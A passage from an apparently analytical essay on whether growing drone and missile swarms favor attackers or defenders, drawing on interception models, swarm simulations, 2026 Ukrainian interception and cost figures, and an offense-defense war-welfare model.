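With P at 0.8 and Q at 1, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce 2 hits, and 100 against 100 produce 20. The share that gets through stays at 20 percent, but the number of hits grows tenfold.

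Whether growth favors the attacker therefore depends on the measure of success. If it takes four hits to sink the ship, the chance of sinking it is 12 percent in the smaller attack and nearly 100 percent in the larger one. But an attacker deciding whether one more missile is worth its price faces the same choice in both attacks, because each hit still takes five missiles on average.

A defender that wants to keep the number of hits at 2 has to add interceptors much faster than the attacker adds missiles. Against 100 missiles it needs about 263 interceptors, 26 times as many as it needed against 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would interfere with one another and a ship can carry only so many. They conclude that growth in missile numbers probably favors the attacker at every scale.

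### Can defensive drones fill the sky?

Saturation is more plausible with defensive drones, which can hover near a target, coordinate their movements and engage several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe still say it is far from certain that growth would eventually favor the defender.

Growth helps the defender only if each attacker faces more interception attempts as the swarms get larger. Interceptors that can engage several attackers in turn aren't enough by themselves. If every interceptor in the missile example could make three attempts, only 0.8 percent of the attackers would get through instead of 20 percent, but the number of hits would still rise tenfold whenever both sides grew tenfold.

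That could happen if defensive drones fill the airspace around a target and survive their encounters. Suppose that an attacker on its way in runs into an average of one defender for every 100 in the air, and that each encounter stops it with probability 0.8. If encounters happen at random, the expected number of hits is

A × exp(−0.8 × D/100)

The table compares this with interceptors that work only once.

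| Drones on each side | Hits if each interceptor makes one attempt | Hits if defenders fill the airspace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 20 | 45 |
| 300 | 60 | 27 |
| 500 | 100 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.3 |

At low numbers, the hovering swarm does worse because most attackers never meet a defender. Its results begin to improve at 125 drones per side, and at 1,000 almost no attackers get through. The volume of airspace plays the same role as the number of windows in the burglary example. If the defenders had to cover ten times as much airspace, the turning point would come at 1,250 drones per side.

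An interceptor that destroys itself by ramming its target belongs in the middle column, even if its guidance is sophisticated. The last column is also optimistic, since a large enough wave of attackers could keep every defender busy at once, and attackers could shoot the defenders down.

### Simulated swarms

Some simulations do let the two swarms shoot at each other. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, sent 50 to 100 attacking drones against 30 to 400 defending ones. The share of attackers that survived followed a simple curve. If the logarithm in their formula is the natural one, it simplifies to

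share surviving = A*² / (A*² + D²)

which is Tullock's formula with m equal to 2. A* is an "effective" number of attackers, proportional to the actual number. Doubling both swarms therefore leaves the surviving share unchanged and doubles the number of survivors, as in the missile model.

The formula fits worst near the number of drones the defender needs to succeed, which is where accuracy matters most to the defender. Clark and colleagues estimate that the defender succeeds once it has about twice as many drones as the effective number of attackers, but the formula predicts that 20 percent of the attackers would survive at that point. The swarms also had at most 100 attackers, so the results are weak evidence about swarms of thousands.

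In the simulations, the outcome depended on software and weapon range as well as numbers. In one battle between 40 attackers and 40 defenders with identical weapons, the attackers destroyed every defender and the target. They won because their software steered them around the defenders, which did not try to avoid them. Weapon range mattered even more. When the range of the defenders' weapons fell below a critical value, the effective size of the attacking swarm rose by a factor of 10 to 100.

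Better software can also help the defender. *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, compares ways of assigning and steering interceptors. Against intruders that could evade, tactics that anticipated the intruders' best responses raised the defense's success rate from 94.6 to 96.8 percent, which removed about two fifths of the failures without adding drones. AI that improves tactics in this way changes the success function itself.

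*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) held the attack at 50 drones and varied the defense from 1 to 70. The target's chance of being destroyed fell sharply within a narrow range of defender numbers. Near that range, a few extra drones could decide the outcome. But because the attacking swarm never grew, the simulation can't show which side gains when both swarms grow.

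### Drones over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best public data on drones used in large numbers. Russia launches long-range Shahed-type attack drones, along with cheaper decoys, and Ukraine tries to stop them with guns, missiles, aircraft, electronic jamming and interceptor drones.

Ukraine's defense improved in the first months of 2026. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that the interception rate rose from 80.2 percent in December to 90 percent in March. The share getting through roughly halved, so the number getting through would have fallen unless Russia had nearly doubled its launches. According to Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 aircraft by May.

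Russia then switched to jet-powered drones, which are faster and harder to stop. Harasym and colleagues counted about 350 launched in June and 1,500 in July, and UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold* reports about 2,800 in August. The table shows what happened next.

| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share intercepted | Number not intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
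| September | 2,730 | 55% | about 1,230 |
| October | about 4,000 | about 67% | about 1,340 |
| November 22–28 | 1,126 | 77% | 255 |

The September figures come from President Zelensky and are repeated in Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. The October row combines two sources. Katola (2026), in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*, reports that a third of the jet drones evaded interception, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) reports that 2,688 were stopped. For the November week, the number of launches comes from h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), and the number not intercepted comes from Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

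Between September and October, the defense stopped a larger share of the jet drones, but a larger number got through. By late November, it was probably improving on both measures. At the pace of one week in late November, about 1,090 of 4,830 jet drones would get through in a 30-day month, although one week is a small sample.

The rising interception rate counts against the missile model's constant share, but it isn't evidence of saturation. Ukraine was developing new interceptors and learning to use them during these months, so the success function was changing along with the numbers. It had also changed in Russia's favor when the jet drones arrived. Ukraine's defense against those drones was far from saturation because it relied on a few dozen aircraft. Commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi said in December that F-16 fighters accounted for 40 percent of the jet drones shot down, and that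 missiles for the fighters were in short supply.

Russia has also exploited gaps, as the invasion model predicts. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that jet drones give Russia some freedom to concentrate its missiles on fewer targets, according to *Fewer targets, more waves* (Vivdych, 2026).

Nearly all these numbers come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons both to reassure the public and to persuade allies that Ukraine needs more weapons. Drapatyi put the interception rate for ordinary Shaheds at 95 to 100 percent, depending on the weather. A week earlier, the General Staff had reported 91 percent for a broader group that included decoys. Not every unintercepted drone hits something valuable.

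Harm to civilians is a more direct measure, but it includes harm from every kind of weapon. The United Nations found that Ukrainian civilian deaths in October 2026 were 95 percent higher than a year earlier. Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop than drones, and Ukraine intercepted only 8 percent of the missiles from September to November, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). The rise in deaths therefore can't show how well the defense against drones is working.

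### What it costs to stop a drone

Budgets limit how many weapons each side can field. If an interceptor costs c dollars and succeeds with probability P, stopping one drone costs c/P on average. A $2,000 interceptor that succeeds half the time therefore costs $4,000 per drone stopped.

Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*, reports that stopping one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon. The estimate comes from volunteer Serhii Sternenko's foundation, which favors interceptor drones and so has an interest in the comparison.

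Even when both sides have equal budgets, the outcome can depend on which interceptor the defender has. Suppose each side has $100 million and an attacking drone costs $100,000, so the attacker can buy 1,000 drones. A defender that spends $4 million per kill can stop 25 of them, while one that spends $2,000 per kill can stop all 1,000 for $2 million.

An interceptor that costs more than its target can still be worth firing. A $4 million missile with an 80 percent chance of saving a $10 million power station prevents $8 million of expected damage. The price ratio matters more in a long war, because it helps determine which side runs out first.

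The United States and its allies used up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in the Middle East in three days in early 2026, then asked Ukraine for help with cheaper defenses. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the interest in Ukraine's interceptors. The spending shows how expensive defending with missiles can be, but we would need counts of launches and interceptions to tell how well the defense worked.

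Jet drones have raised costs on both sides. They lack the low price that was the main advantage of earlier models, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026). They also fly at up to 650 kilometers an hour, so an interceptor has to be faster than the $1,000 kind. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee, said engineers can design such interceptors, but the main difficulty is making them cheaply in large numbers (NV, *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*, 2026). Zelensky said Russian documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, 2026).

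### Fewer pilots or more weapons?

The Ukrainian figures are only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons, because the published counts don't separate autonomous drones from others. Many Shahed-type drones fly to preset coordinates. Others carry a camera and a live link that let an operator steer them. Neither kind is autonomous in the sense used here, because a person chooses the target.

Autonomy might help the defender more than the attacker when interceptors face attack drones. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates already needs no pilot, so Russia can launch hundreds at once. An interceptor has to find and follow a moving target, often with a pilot's help. Suppose a defender has 300 interceptors but only 100 crews, each with time for one attempt, and each attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time. If 300 drones attack, 220 get through. If AI could fly all 300 interceptors as well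 as the crews do, only 60 would get through.

Autonomy could help the attacker in other ways, by letting drones recognize moving targets, keep going when jamming cuts their link to an operator, or dodge interceptors, as the simulated attackers that won at even numbers did. Whether autonomy helps the attacker or the defender more depends on how much of each side's work still needs people. If mainly the defender is short of pilots, autonomy removes a limit on the defender that the attacker no longer faces.

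### When attackers gain and everyone loses

A change that favors attackers doesn't necessarily make the world worse, and the most harmful balance may lie somewhere in the middle. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two identical states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The attacker's chance of winning is

p = zA / (zA + D)

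This is a Tullock contest in which each unit of the attacker's arms counts z times. A higher z means a larger offensive advantage.

States do best when z is very low, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. As z rises, states need more arms to keep the peace, until no army they can afford would deter an attack and war becomes the only equilibrium. But once attackers have the advantage, raising z further makes war less costly.

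When z is higher, extra arms affect the outcome less. If two equally armed states fight with z at 1, adding 1 percent to the attacker's arms raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points. With z at 10, the gain is only about 0.08 points, so states have less reason to spend heavily. Wars also end sooner when z is higher. Each military operation ends in stalemate with probability 1/(z + 1), so a war takes 1 + 1/z operations on average. That is 11 operations if z is 0.1, 2 if z is 1, and 1.1 if z is 10.

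The combined welfare of the two states is therefore highest with a strong defensive advantage, lowest in between, and higher again with a strong offensive advantage. Bressler and colleagues point to Japan around 1600, where siege cannons and permanent armies helped end more than a century of civil war.

This is a weak reason to welcome weapons that favor attackers. The model assumes that the winner of a war eliminates the loser and never needs arms again. Drones that make it easier to destroy power stations, but not to occupy a country, would not let a state end a war that way. A state could face the high costs of a strong attack without the short war that is supposed to follow. The welfare measure also leaves out personal freedom and harm to other countries. Bressler and colleagues urge caution, noting that leaders have often started wars because they wrongly believed they would win quickly.

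Their result also has an exception: if war is so damaging that even certain victory is worse than peace, nobody attacks, however large the offensive advantage. They suggest that nuclear weapons may have put many countries in this position. Defenses that reliably stopped nuclear missiles could weaken that protection, so a technology that makes attacks less likely to succeed could still make war more likely.
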